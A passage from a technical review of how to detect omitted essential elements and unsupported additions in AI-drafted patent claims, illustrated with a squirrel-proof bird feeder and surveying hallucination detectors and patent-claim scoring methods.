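The learned method did clearly better, but the clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that either of them confirmed. The review included no sentences known to be unimportant, so it can't show how often the clinicians would have confirmed one by mistake. It also didn't measure how many omissions the method missed. The top 100 sentences included only about 52% of the sentences reflected in the clinicians' own summaries, although many of the rest may have repeated the same facts.

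Patent offices hold millions of descriptions paired with granted claims, so someone could train a similar model to predict which sentences of a description end up in claim 1. It would probably be good at finding the usual parts of a device but might be worse at finding the new part, which is rare in earlier patents. It would also learn to predict limits that applicants added only to satisfy an examiner.

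### A procedure for patent claims

None of these experiments used patent claims, but the same approach should work for them with one important change. A clinical note should contain most of the listed facts, while a good independent claim leaves out most of what the description discloses. Even in clinical notes, flagging absent supporting facts as well as critical ones raised detection to 59.0% but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. With claims, a checker that flagged every absent element would object to every good claim. The procedure therefore depends heavily on its second step:

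1. List every component, step, relation and numerical limit in the source, without looking at the draft.
2. Mark each element as essential, optional or doubtful, and write down why. The test is whether the invention would still solve its stated problem without it.
3. For each independent claim, quote the words that recite the element, or record that there are none.
4. Record every essential element that is absent or only partly present, and send the doubtful ones to the attorney or the inventor.

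The quotation in the third step makes the result easy to verify, because a program can check that the quoted words appear in the claim.

Suppose an inventor sends this disclosure:

> Squirrels empty ordinary bird feeders. My feeder has a clear seed tube with feeding holes near the bottom. A metal sleeve slides up and down the outside of the tube. A spring holds the sleeve up, so the holes stay open while birds feed. When a squirrel climbs onto the sleeve, its weight pulls the sleeve down over the holes. The spring must hold at least 100 grams, or larger birds will close the feeder too. The sleeve can also have a ring-shaped perch.

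A model drafts two claims:

> 1. A bird feeder comprising a seed tube with feeding holes, a sleeve that slides along the outside of the tube, a spring connected to the sleeve, and a ring-shaped perch on the sleeve.
> 2. The bird feeder of claim 1, wherein the sleeve covers the feeding holes when an animal pulls it down.

The check of claim 1 gives these results:

| Element in the disclosure | Essential? | Words in claim 1 | Result |
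|---|---|---|---|
| Seed tube with feeding holes | Yes | "a seed tube with feeding holes" | Present |
| Tube is clear | No | None | No action |
| Sleeve slides on the outside of the tube | Yes | "a sleeve that slides along the outside of the tube" | Present |
| Sleeve is metal | No reason given | None | Ask the inventor |
| Spring holds the sleeve up, so the holes stay open | Yes | "a spring connected to the sleeve" | Partly present |
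| A squirrel's weight pulls the sleeve down over the holes | Yes | None | Missing |
| Spring holds at least 100 grams | Doubtful | None | Ask the attorney |
| Ring-shaped perch | No | "a ring-shaped perch on the sleeve" | Unneeded limitation |

Claim 1 has all the main components, so a check for missing components would find none. But the claim never requires the sleeve to close the holes, which is how the feeder keeps squirrels out. The omission rate is 25% if the partly present spring counts as present and 50% if it counts as missing.

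The closing movement does appear in claim 2, so a checker that searched both claims together would mark it as present. The clinical judges similarly overlooked an omission when the fact missing from one section appeared under another heading. GPT-4o's drafts for the lens package had the same fault as the claims here, because they mentioned the blind holes only in dependent claims. This checking error is easier to fix for patents than for clinical notes because claims are numbered and the checker can look at each independent claim separately.

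A corrected claim 1 could omit the perch and end with "a spring that holds the sleeve clear of the holes until an animal's weight pulls the sleeve down over them".

### Where the procedure fails

The procedure finds an omission only if all of its steps work:

chance of finding an omission = chance that the element is on the list × chance that the checker marks it as essential × chance that the checker notices it is absent

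If these chances were 90%, 80% and 80%, the procedure would find 58% of the omissions.

An incomplete list is the hardest failure to notice. If a model shortens two sentences of the disclosure to "spring-loaded sleeve" in the list, the checker will find a spring and a sleeve in claim 1 and report no gap. If lists were as incomplete as the written plans in Jiang and colleagues' test, and omissions were spread evenly across the elements, even perfect checking would miss over 40% of the omissions. The share could be higher if the same model drafted the claims and made the list, since it might overlook the same element both times.

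A better prompt and an audit can help a lot. Fox and colleagues' first prompt for listing facts left serious faults in the lists for 19 of 57 real recordings, even after one round of correction. Their final version left serious faults in 4. The audited lists recovered 646 of 650 known facts from consultations the researchers wrote themselves.

A model may also mistake a partial list for a complete one. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize that a missing entry proves something only if the list is complete. For example, a full index of a conference can show that no paper had a certain title, but the top 20 search results can't. Models from three families often made this mistake. A checking tool should therefore report "no gaps among the 8 listed elements" instead of "nothing is missing".

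The other main failure is misjudging what is essential. Two models that graded the importance of the same clinical details without written criteria agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two graders in a similar test reached 0.66. For claims, the rubric could be whether the invention would still solve its problem without the element, but this doesn't settle every case.

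The disclosure gives no reason for the feeder's sleeve to be metal, so a model would probably mark the material as optional. But the inventor may know that squirrels gnaw through plastic. If so, the attorney has to decide whether the claim needs a sleeve that resists gnawing.

The 100-gram limit could cause the opposite error. If the checker marks it as essential and the drafter adds it to claim 1, a competitor can avoid the claim with a spring that holds 90 grams, which is enough for most garden birds. But the disclosure says the spring "must" hold 100 grams, and a European examiner can require claim 1 to include any feature that the description presents as essential. If the inventor confirms that a weaker spring would also work, the attorney should change that statement in the disclosure before filing and put the limit in a dependent claim.

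## How can an unsupported addition be detected?

A checker can find unsupported additions by searching the source for a passage that supports each statement in the draft. Drafts from current models still need this check. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarize a given document. The latest models from four leading AI companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

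### Checking each element against the source

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the draft into single statements. For a claim, this means one statement per element, including the relations between parts.
2. Search the source for passages that might support each statement.
3. Test whether each passage entails the statement.
4. Judge each statement by its best passage, then report the unsupported ones and their share of the total.

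Splitting the text helps because one wrong detail is easy to miss when the rest is right. On one set of news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson's checker caught 33 of 57 unsupported statements, while one of its component models caught 21 when it read each summary as a whole. They attribute about half of the cases that only the full checker got right to reading the summary one sentence at a time. Some methods split further, into triples of subject, relation and object such as (screw, fixes, spring), although Malin and colleagues warn that this can lose complex or implied content. For the search step, Knappich and colleagues' prompt for examining claims has the model look up each term separately, because a combined query gives less specific results.

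Take the squirrel-proof bird feeder again. Suppose the inventor confirmed that a weaker spring would also work, so the attorney made the 100-gram limit optional. The attorney also added the sentence "A screw fixes the spring to the tube" and filed the result as the description. A model later drafts this amended claim:

> A bird feeder comprising a clear seed tube with feeding holes near the bottom, a metal sleeve that slides up and down the outside of the tube, a spring that holds the sleeve up until a squirrel's weight pulls it down over the holes, a fastener that fixes the spring to the tube, a ring-shaped perch on the sleeve, and a lid that closes the top of the tube.

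Counting each phrase as one element, the check gives these results:

| Element | Best passage in the description | Entailed? | Supported under European law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tube with holes | "a clear seed tube with feeding holes near the bottom" | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding metal sleeve | "A metal sleeve slides up and down the outside of the tube" | Yes | Yes |
| Spring that yields to a squirrel | The sentence on the spring and the sentence on the squirrel, together | Yes | Yes |
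| Fastener | "A screw fixes the spring to the tube" | Yes | Normally no |
| Ring-shaped perch | "The sleeve can also have a ring-shaped perch" | No | Yes |
| Lid | None | No | No |

Each test marks four of the six elements as supported, which gives an unsupported-addition rate of 33%, but their results differ for the fastener and the perch. Two tests can therefore give the same rate even when some of their results are wrong.

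The perch problem is easy to fix, but the fastener problem is harder. For the perch, the checker can ask whether the description discloses a version of the feeder that has one, and the answer is yes.

### Long sources

The spring element needs two sentences of the description, and neither is enough alone. Early entailment checkers compared single sentences, so they would probably have marked it as unsupported. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, designed a method called SCALE to avoid this problem. It divides the source into chunks of 512 tokens and asks a small language model, Flan-T5, whether each chunk implies the statement. The model's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No" give a probability of entailment, and the statement keeps the highest one:

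support(statement) = max over all chunks of P(chunk entails statement)

SCALE takes the maximum score across chunks because one supporting passage is enough. But each additional chunk is another chance to find support where there is none. Shea and Yu put the average patent description at about 13,500 tokens, or 27 chunks. If each irrelevant chunk had a 1% chance of passing as support, and the chances were independent, the invented lid would pass 24% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁷). SCALE can also miss support spread over two distant chunks.

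Lattimer and colleagues tested SCALE on summaries of 52 television scripts, which averaged about 6,000 tokens. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen sound statement above a randomly chosen faulty one, where guessing gives 0.5. SCALE scored 0.76. The best competing method scored 0.74 and took six times as long, and a method that compared single sentences scored 0.42. On a different measure, macro-F1, GPT-4 scored 78 and a larger version of SCALE scored 74, even though the researchers had chosen the best cutoff for SCALE.

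To show a reviewer the evidence, SCALE halves the source, keeps the half that scores higher, and repeats until one line is left. For a script of 309 lines, that takes about 18 tests instead of 309. It found the right line only 47% of the time, compared with 34% and 41% for the two competing methods. The search never returns to a discarded half, so it can't correct a wrong choice at the first split.

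### How accurate are the best checkers?

The main public benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 test statements, each paired with a source text and a human verdict. It scores balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported statements accepted + share of unsupported statements caught)

HalluGuard's results list Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, at 77.6%. By November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's system and a model called nimble-v4-max shared the best published score, about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells their system, which queries two fast models and usually a slower, stronger one as well. It counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree.

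| Checker | Unsupported statements caught | False alarms on supported statements | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.2% | 18.1% | 79.5% |
| First fast model alone | 66.6% | 10.9% | 77.9% |
| Second fast model alone | 66.3% | 11.6% | 77.3% |

The full system, which combines several models, catches more unsupported additions than either fast model but also raises more false alarms. On a sample of about 3,000 statements, its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 79.6% for the stronger model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

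At these rates, if a draft recited 100 elements and 10 were unsupported, the full system would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 90. Only a third of its flags would be correct, which would make reviewing them tedious.

Patent drafts could be even harder to check, because a patent description can easily run to 10,000 words, while about 88% of the benchmark's statements have a source shorter than 800 words. The system's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 or more, although the mix of datasets also differed.

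### Where entailment and patent law disagree

The word "fastener" has the same problem here as in the earlier amendment from "nail" to "fastener". The sentence about the screw entails that there is a fastener, but the description discloses no rivets, clips or glue. The broader word would therefore normally fail the European test, which allows only what follows "directly and unambiguously" from the application.

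American law may be more lenient here. Under its written-description requirement, the application must show that the inventor possessed what the claim covers. A skilled mechanic might read "screw" as standing for any ordinary fastener, in which case the broader word has support. It isn't enough that a rivet would have been an obvious substitute. In chemistry, where a small change to a compound can change how it behaves, one example usually supports a much narrower range. The broader term would pass an entailment test in all of these cases because the test depends only on the meaning of the words.

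Deleting a word can broaden a claim in the same way. The description discloses only a metal sleeve. If the attorney strikes out "metal" from the claim, an entailment checker will still pass it, because every remaining word about the sleeve matches the description. A checker for amendments should therefore check whether the passage discloses the element as broadly as the claim states it, and should show the reviewer any qualifying words that the claim leaves out.

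A claim can also combine supported elements in a way the application doesn't support. Suppose the description includes a second version of the feeder, in which a counterweight replaces the spring and the sleeve has a rain cover. A model then drafts a claim to a feeder with the spring and the rain cover. Each element has a supporting passage, but no version has both. European examiners normally reject such a claim unless the application points to the combination, and American law also requires support for the combination as a whole. Checking each element separately can't reveal this problem, so the checker has to record which version each passage describes and then determine whether any one version contains all the elements.

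*Pat-DEVAL* (2026), a method for grading patent descriptions written from research papers, separates the factual and legal questions. Its prompt instructs an LLM judge to compare the draft with the source element by element before considering whether the inventor possessed the invention and whether a skilled reader could reproduce it. The same separation would help with claims, since the term "fastener" passes a factual comparison but can still fail the legal test.

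### Citations for each element

A drafting tool can attach a quotation from the source to every element of a claim. A simple program can then check whether the quoted words appear in the source, which catches invented quotations with very little computation. This check doesn't establish whether the quotation supports the element. For example, a model could cite the genuine quotation "a clear seed tube" as support for the lid.

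The tool should therefore allow the answer "no passage found". Roig's tests on artificial leases showed how hard it is to collect scattered facts. Roig also found that models good at finding facts in documents may still invent facts that the documents don't contain.

Cited sources often do not support the statements they are cited for. One part of LLM-AggreFact comes from research on whether the sources cited by AI search engines support their answers. Of the 1,088 statements in that part, 299 (27%) lacked support in the accompanying text. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 69% of these and wrongly rejected 14% of the supported statements.

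The closest evidence from patents concerns novelty. Ikoma and Mitamura (2025), in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, gave models a claim and the paragraphs that a US examiner had cited against the application, and asked whether those paragraphs contained every element of the claim. Llama 3 70B did best, with 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right about 92% of the claims that had something new, but only 33% of those whose elements the examiner had found in full. A tool that checked claims for support and had the same tendency would wrongly flag many supported claims to attorneys.

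Ikoma and Mitamura also read 20 of the model's explanations and found no invented content. In all six wrong verdicts, the model missed a match that the examiner had accepted, and in three of them the cited text only implied the element. In another case, the model reached the right verdict but did not identify a "speculative instruction prefix" as an example of the claim's broader "latent modification instruction". The task is also hard for people, and one of the researchers got only 12 of 20 cases right without the drawings.

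Entailment is a better test of novelty than of support. An earlier feeder with a screw defeats the novelty of a claim to a feeder with a fastener, because a screw is a fastener. But if the applicant's own description mentions only a screw, it may not support a claim to fasteners in general. A tool built to find matches in earlier patents could therefore approve unsupported generalizations when an attorney uses it to check claims against the applicant's description.

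Citations are still useful because they make human review easier. *DeepFact* (2026) tested fact-checking of AI-written research reports and found that experts were more reliable when they worked as auditors over several rounds than when they labelled statements once. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%, compared with 83.4% for the automatic checker.

### Supported elements that don't belong in the claim

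Even a perfect support checker would approve an unneeded limitation such as the ring-shaped perch, because the source supports it.

To find one, a checker has to compare the claim with what the invention needs. It can delete each element in turn and ask three questions:

- Would the feeder still keep squirrels out?
- Would the claim still differ from earlier feeders?
- Does the application disclose the feeder without that element?

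The perch is probably unnecessary, because the sleeve works without it and it is described as optional. The tube probably doesn't need to be clear to keep squirrels out either, but only a clear tube is described, so removing "clear" after filing might add new content. The test is most useful before filing, when the attorney can still add "the tube may be clear or opaque" to the description, if the inventor agrees.

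Answering the question about earlier feeders requires searching earlier patents and making a reliable comparison with each one. Ikoma and Mitamura's results suggest that the models they tested could not make such comparisons well.

### Detectors that don't use the source

Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the draft. The simplest use the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. For a statement of n tokens:

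perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A high perplexity means the model assigned a low probability to its own wording. But the probability may have been low only because the model could have written either "attached" or "fixed", a choice that doesn't affect whether the source supports the element.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty about meaning instead. Their method asks the model the same question several times and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. It then computes

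semantic entropy = −[p(C₁) ln p(C₁) + p(C₂) ln p(C₂) + …]

where p(C) is the probability of the answers in a cluster or, in a simpler version, their share of the sample. For example, the feeder notes don't give the length of the tube. If a model names five different lengths twice each in ten attempts, the semantic entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. If all ten answers have the same meaning, it is zero.

Across 30 combinations of models and short-answer tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. For long texts, the method splits the text into facts, writes questions that each fact would answer, and has the model answer them again. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each fact was true, but the test covered only 150 facts from 21 biographies.

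Neither method would catch the lid. Bird feeders commonly have lids, so the model might write "lid" with high probability and repeat it in all ten samples, which would make the semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. *SelfCheck-Eval* has a similar weakness because one of its modules relies on invented content looking unusual beside typical answers. These methods are better at catching invented numbers, which tend to vary between samples, than invented standard parts.

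Experiments with factual questions confirm that detectors can miss errors a model makes consistently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can repeat the same false answer with high certainty in different settings, even when they can also produce the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on two open models. The detectors missed an average of 34% of the errors that survived every rewording of the question. Of those errors, they missed 50% of the ones that the model also stated without hedging after being told it could say "I don't know". The results varied widely between detectors.

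### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing each token. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognize invented names, dates and citations:

probability that token i is part of an invention = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

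Here hᵢ is the list of activations for the token, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the training labels by searching the web.

The table shows results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The "caught" columns give the share of invented items found when the false-alarm rate is 10%.

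| Method | General topics: AUC | General topics: caught | Medical questions: AUC | Medical questions: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes did far better than the uncertainty methods on long text, although their labels were imperfect. In a test, the labelling procedure caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items. Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies seldom give to customers. A law firm could instead run the draft through an open model fitted with a probe, since probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC on text from other models.

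For patents, the bigger problem is that these probes learned to detect falsehoods about the world. A lid added to a bird feeder is an error only because the inventor never mentioned one. Probes for drafting would need training examples labeled by whether a given source supports them. These probes might have a signal to detect, because *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites evidence that models contradict their source when they attend to their own text instead.

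### Answer length as a detector

Some reported progress in detection came from how researchers scored it. Many counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE-L. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested six detectors, using an LLM judge to decide which answers were correct. On one set of questions answered by Mistral 7B, the AUC of the perplexity detector fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

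ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, so a detector that responded only to length could look accurate. The study therefore tested answer length as a detector, using the LLM judge's verdicts. The figures are AUCs averaged over three sets of questions.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Eigenscore, which compares activations across samples | 0.75 | 0.69 |
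| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in their length | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Answer length detected wrong answers as well as several complex detectors did, because wrong answers tended to be longer. According to the paper's introduction, length rivals or exceeds methods such as semantic entropy, but on average semantic entropy scored about 0.02 higher than the better length measure for each model. The test covered only short answers from two small models. Patent claims can be long for good reasons, so anyone testing a detector on them should compare supported and unsupported elements of similar length.

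## How far can automatic scores for patent claims be trusted?

Automatic scores can rank drafting systems fairly well, but they do not reliably show whether a particular claim omits a required element or adds an unsupported one. Many are computed without the source document, which is needed to check for either error. Researchers have also validated the scores mostly against experts' opinions of quality rather than counts of these errors.

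### Why similarity to a reference can mislead

ROUGE-1 compares the words of a draft with those of a reference claim. A common version is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the draft + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "A lighted pencil comprising a shaft and a light attached to the shaft", which has 13 words.

| Draft | What changed | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A lighted pencil comprising a barrel and a lamp fixed to the barrel | Only the wording | 69% |
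| A lighted pencil comprising a shaft and a light | The attachment is missing | 82% |
| A lighted pencil comprising a shaft and a waterproof light attached to the shaft | "Waterproof" is new | 96% |

The first draft is the only one with the right elements, but it gets the lowest score. Replacing it with either of the others would raise the score, even though the claim would lose or gain an element.

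Embedding scores such as BERTScore compare vectors that represent each word in its context. They can treat "lamp" as close to "light", so a draft that uses a synonym loses less of its score. But they average over all the words, so one missing element barely changes the score of a long claim. Words such as "parallel" and "perpendicular" also appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors, although swapping them changes what the claim covers.

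The Dis2Pat results show how much BERTScore depends on style. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on patent claims raised its BERTScore from 83.2 to 87.3, but Jiang and colleagues found that its score for scope rose only from 82.8 to 83.6. Patent-MAF, which uses the same fine-tuned model to draft claims, scored 88.3 on BERTScore and GPT-5 scored 83.8, but the patent experts preferred GPT-5's drafts on most criteria.

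The same problem affects other patent documents. *PatRe* (2026) had models write office actions, the letters in which examiners explain their decisions. ROUGE-L scores were almost unrelated to whether the decision was correct (Kendall's tau of 0.03).

### A scorer trained on expert comparisons

Jiang, Scherz and Goetz (2025), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims*, collected 1,228 expert comparisons and trained a scorer called PatClaimEval on 1,044 of them. In each comparison, experts had the reference claims and recorded which of two generated sets was better, or that the two were equal, on completeness, clarity, consistent terms, links between features and overall quality.

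PatClaimEval uses Longformer, a small language model that can read 4,096 tokens. It reads the reference and one generated set together and produces a score between 0 and 1. There is a separate model for each of the five criteria. The training method is a variation on contrastive learning, which teaches a model from the differences between examples. If the experts preferred set B to set C, the loss is

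loss = max(0, m − (score of B − score of C))

where m is the lead that B should have. With m set to 0.3, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.2, and the loss disappears once B leads by 0.3. If the experts called the sets equal, the loss penalizes only a difference larger than a small tolerance.

On the other 184 comparisons, PatClaimEval had a Kendall's tau of 0.400 with the experts on completeness and 0.477 on overall quality, the highest of any method tested. Its lead is less clear in how often it correctly chose between better, worse and equal. On completeness it was right 52.7% of the time, only three comparisons more than METEOR (51.1%), a word-overlap score that accepts synonyms. A GPT-4 judge was right 54.8% of the time. The researchers chose the test comparisons at random, so some of the same patents may have appeared in training.

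### Scorers that read only the claim

In *PatentScore*, Yoo, Xu and Cao (2025) scored 400 first claims written by GPT-4o-mini on seven components. The same model graded each claim ten times on each of six components: structure, punctuation, antecedent basis, references between elements, validity and uniqueness, and vague scope. The seventh is BERTScore, which compares the claim with the human-written one.

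PatentScore weights each component by how far agreement with three experts fell when that component was removed. BERTScore got a weight of 0.001, and the other six components got about 0.16 or 0.17 each. The final score's correlation with the experts' average was 0.819, compared with 0.818 for equal weights, so the choice of weights hardly matters. PatentScore is close to a plain average of six grades that GPT-4o-mini gives without seeing the reference or the description.

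The correlation therefore doesn't show that PatentScore can detect missing content. In one printed example, the human claim recites "extracting features" and GPT-4o-mini's version "processing features". A scorer that reads only the generated claim can't detect that a more specific step was lost.

The scoring instructions might even lead to higher scores for claims with unsupported additions. In an earlier version of *PatentScore*, the example claim that gets full marks for structure ends with "wherein the processor updates rules based on feedback". The examples with lower marks lack that condition. If an inventor's processor never updated rules, the condition would be an unsupported addition, but the claim would be just as well formed.

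ACE, from April 2026, also reads only claim text, but its aim is to find specific faults. Yoo, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Efficient Evaluation for Reliable Patent Claim Generation*, built it in two stages. A small model called the gatekeeper divides its probability among six outcomes: valid, or one of five errors. The errors are

- a missing antecedent basis,
- a wrong reference to another claim,
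- a logical contradiction,
- vague terms, and
- faulty format.

If the gatekeeper is unsure, the claim goes to a fine-tuned Llama-3-70B, which lists the claim's parts and checks them against legal requirements before giving a verdict. ACE measures the gatekeeper's uncertainty by entropy:

U = −[P(valid) ln P(valid) + P(invalid) ln P(invalid)]

P(invalid) is the sum of the five error probabilities. In the main test, ACE sent the most uncertain 20% of claims, those with an uncertainty U above 0.0762, to the larger model. The gatekeeper therefore decides a claim without the larger model only when its confidence is at least about 98.5%.

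Yoo and colleagues write that this measure captures differences among error types, but the printed formula adds the probabilities of those types together first. Suppose the gatekeeper gives 1% to "valid" and 99% to a missing antecedent basis. U is 0.056. If the 99% is instead spread evenly over all five errors, U is still 0.056, although the type of error is now completely uncertain. Entropy over all six outcomes would be 0.056 in the first case and 1.65 in the second. The printed formula is suitable for a pass-or-fail verdict, but with it a claim won't go to the larger model just because the type of error is unclear.

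On a test set drawn from 40,000 examples, ACE had an F1 of 94.95%, compared with 91.58% for the gatekeeper alone. Half of the examples were granted claims, and the other half were granted claims into which two language models had inserted errors, following prompts that asked for 5 to 15 errors in each set of claims. A draft with ten broken references is much easier to catch than a draft with one. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83, which suggests that many of the altered claims could be identified from their wording alone.

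ACE did worse on real rejections. It caught 66.2% of 204 claims that American examiners had rejected as indefinite, while GPT-4o without special training caught 18.0%. Of the 69 claims ACE missed, 38 involved references that ran through several claims, and 17 could be judged only by also reading the description.

This test contained no valid claims, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. When the researchers sent half of the claims to the larger model instead of a fifth, the share of invalid claims caught rose to 86.3%. False alarms might have risen too, but the test couldn't measure them.

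ACE's five error types don't include missing essential elements or unsupported additions. The first draft of the squirrel-proof bird feeder claim never required the sleeve to close the holes, and a later draft added a lid. Both claims are clear and well formed, so ACE could pass them even if it worked perfectly. Yoo and colleagues state that checking whether the description supports a claim is outside ACE's scope.

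### Scorers that read a source

Knappich and colleagues used PEDANTIC, their dataset on the definiteness of patent claims, to test whether models could predict examiners' objections. Their AI agents received a claim and could look up other claims and search the description. The agents also had to name the reason for any objection, and one of the available categories was the omission of essential elements or steps. PEDANTIC is the only dataset discussed here that has a category for elements missing from a claim.

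The results were weak. An agent using Qwen 2.5 72B had an AUC of 0.568, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple statistical model based on word counts and readability reached 0.595, and the two combined reached 0.603. An agent using the smaller 32B model found 35.4% of the examiners' reasons, but only 7.7% of the reasons it gave matched one of theirs. Some of the unmatched reasons may have been real faults that the examiners didn't mention.

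Knappich and colleagues give no separate result for omitted elements, which account for only 55 of the reasons in the test set. The dataset excludes unsupported additions because they fall under a different part of the statute.

*Pat-DEVAL* compares the generated text with its actual source, a research paper, but scores patent descriptions instead of claims. Its judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, lists omissions, distortions and unsupported additions before it assesses the legal requirements. In one published example, the source paper proposes a "Dynamic Gating Module" based on a particular mathematical method, but the generated description mentions only a "filtering unit". The judge records the missing method as an omission.

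Three patent professionals scored 146 descriptions written by Llama-3.1-70B. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68 for technical fidelity and 0.69 on average. When a general instruction to think step by step replaced the legal reasoning steps, the average correlation fell to 0.43. The fidelity score counts both omissions and distortions, so the correlation doesn't show how many omissions the judge found. In the clinical-note experiments, judges detected additions well but omissions poorly, a difference that a combined score would hide.

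The table shows what each scorer could detect in principle if it did its job perfectly.

| Scorer | Reads besides the draft | Missing required element | Unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, BERTScore | Reference claims | Only as a difference from the reference | Only as a difference from the reference |
| PatClaimEval | Reference claims | Only as a difference from the reference | Only as a difference from the reference |
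| PatentScore | Almost nothing; the reference has a weight of 0.001 | No | No |
| ACE | Nothing | No | No |
| PEDANTIC agents | The description and other claims | Yes | No; the task covers only definiteness |
| Pat-DEVAL | The research paper | Yes, in descriptions | Yes, in descriptions |

None of these scorers is designed to detect both errors in a claim by comparing it with the source.

### Reference claims are an imperfect standard

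Two attorneys could write different independent claims for the same invention, and both could be valid, so a granted set of claims is only one of several acceptable answers. *Pat-DEVAL* avoids reference texts for this reason.

The applicant may also have narrowed the claims during examination, as with the pole-vault rack. A scorer that uses the granted claim counts the three elements added later as omissions.

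Agreement with the reference can also be misleading, because a guessed element that happens to match raises the model's score even if the source text doesn't mention it.

Reference claims can influence human experts as well. In the Dis2Pat test, the experts' instructions described the granted patent as the "upper-bound quality reference". Under those instructions, a draft that gave the inventor broader but still valid protection could at best be rated equal to the granted patent. The LLM judge had to decide whether a draft covered the same invention with comparable scope, and this criterion could also penalize a better claim.

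Jiang, Scherz and Goetz acknowledge that patent offices examine claims without a reference, and they recommend research on scorers that don't need one. Reference claims can still help a reviewer who also has the source, because the reviewer can look for places where the generated claims differ from the reference and then check the source to see whether each difference is an error.

### Agreement with experts and among experts

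The Dis2Pat study reports agreement separately for each criterion. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, and the two human reviewers were a licensed patent attorney and a trainee. The last column gives weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Criterion | Judge and experts prefer the same draft | Agreement between the two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 82% | 0.79 |
| Consistency | 76% | 0.73 |
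| Clarity | 68% | 0.71 |
| Legality | 62% | 0.65 |

The judge did best where the reviewers agreed most, so some of its disagreements with them are probably on questions where attorneys also differ. But the percentages aren't corrected for chance. If there were no ties, guessing would give 50%, so 62% on legality is poor. The 82% on completeness is better, but it measures agreement only on which of two drafts seemed more complete, and both drafts could lack the same essential element.

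A second judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on about 82% of the comparisons between claims. Two models can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

How closely experts agree with one another varies widely between studies. In the PatentScore study, the correlations between pairs of experts' scores were 0.795 to 0.847, about as high as the scorer's correlation with the experts' average. The three experts' scores in *PatRe* had an average correlation of 0.73. In the AutoSpec test of patent descriptions, two attorneys' grades hardly agreed.

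A high overall correlation between automatic and human scores can hide a low one on the criterion that matters. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an LLM judge's grades with a patent attorney's and found a correlation of 0.717 overall, but only 0.103 for claim strength. The judge's average grade for claim strength was still close to the attorney's. This can happen when most drafts get similar grades, because the judge can then match the attorney's average without ranking the drafts in the same order.

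Studies also disagree about how well word overlap tracks expert opinion. Jiang, Scherz and Goetz found that it correlated moderately with expert opinion and did better than embedding scores. They suggest that granted claims use precise wording, so drafts that share more of it tend to be better. In the PatentScore study, BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all had slightly negative correlations with expert ratings.

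The choice of drafts may explain part of the difference. The PatClaimEval comparisons included claims from several models of different strengths, while GPT-4o-mini wrote all 400 claims in the main PatentScore test. Similarity scores may distinguish weak models from strong ones but not good claims from bad ones by the same model. That wouldn't explain the negative correlations, though.

Some newer scores have had little validation. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026) uses five automatic measures for amended claims. In a preliminary check of ten cases, the measures moved in the direction an attorney had predicted, but the full comparison with attorneys is still to come. In *IPBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their LLM judge matches human ratings of generated dependent claims better than overlap scores do. They based the judge on the PatentEval error types, which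 include irrelevant additions to a claim but not missing elements.

### The case for automatic scores

Automatic scores are cheap. Yoo and colleagues estimate that ACE costs $1,247 in computing per million claims, or about an eighth of a cent per claim. Research teams couldn't pay attorneys to read thousands of drafts every time they changed a model. ACE also catches broken references, which are common in human drafts. This gives attorneys more time to consider what the claim should cover.

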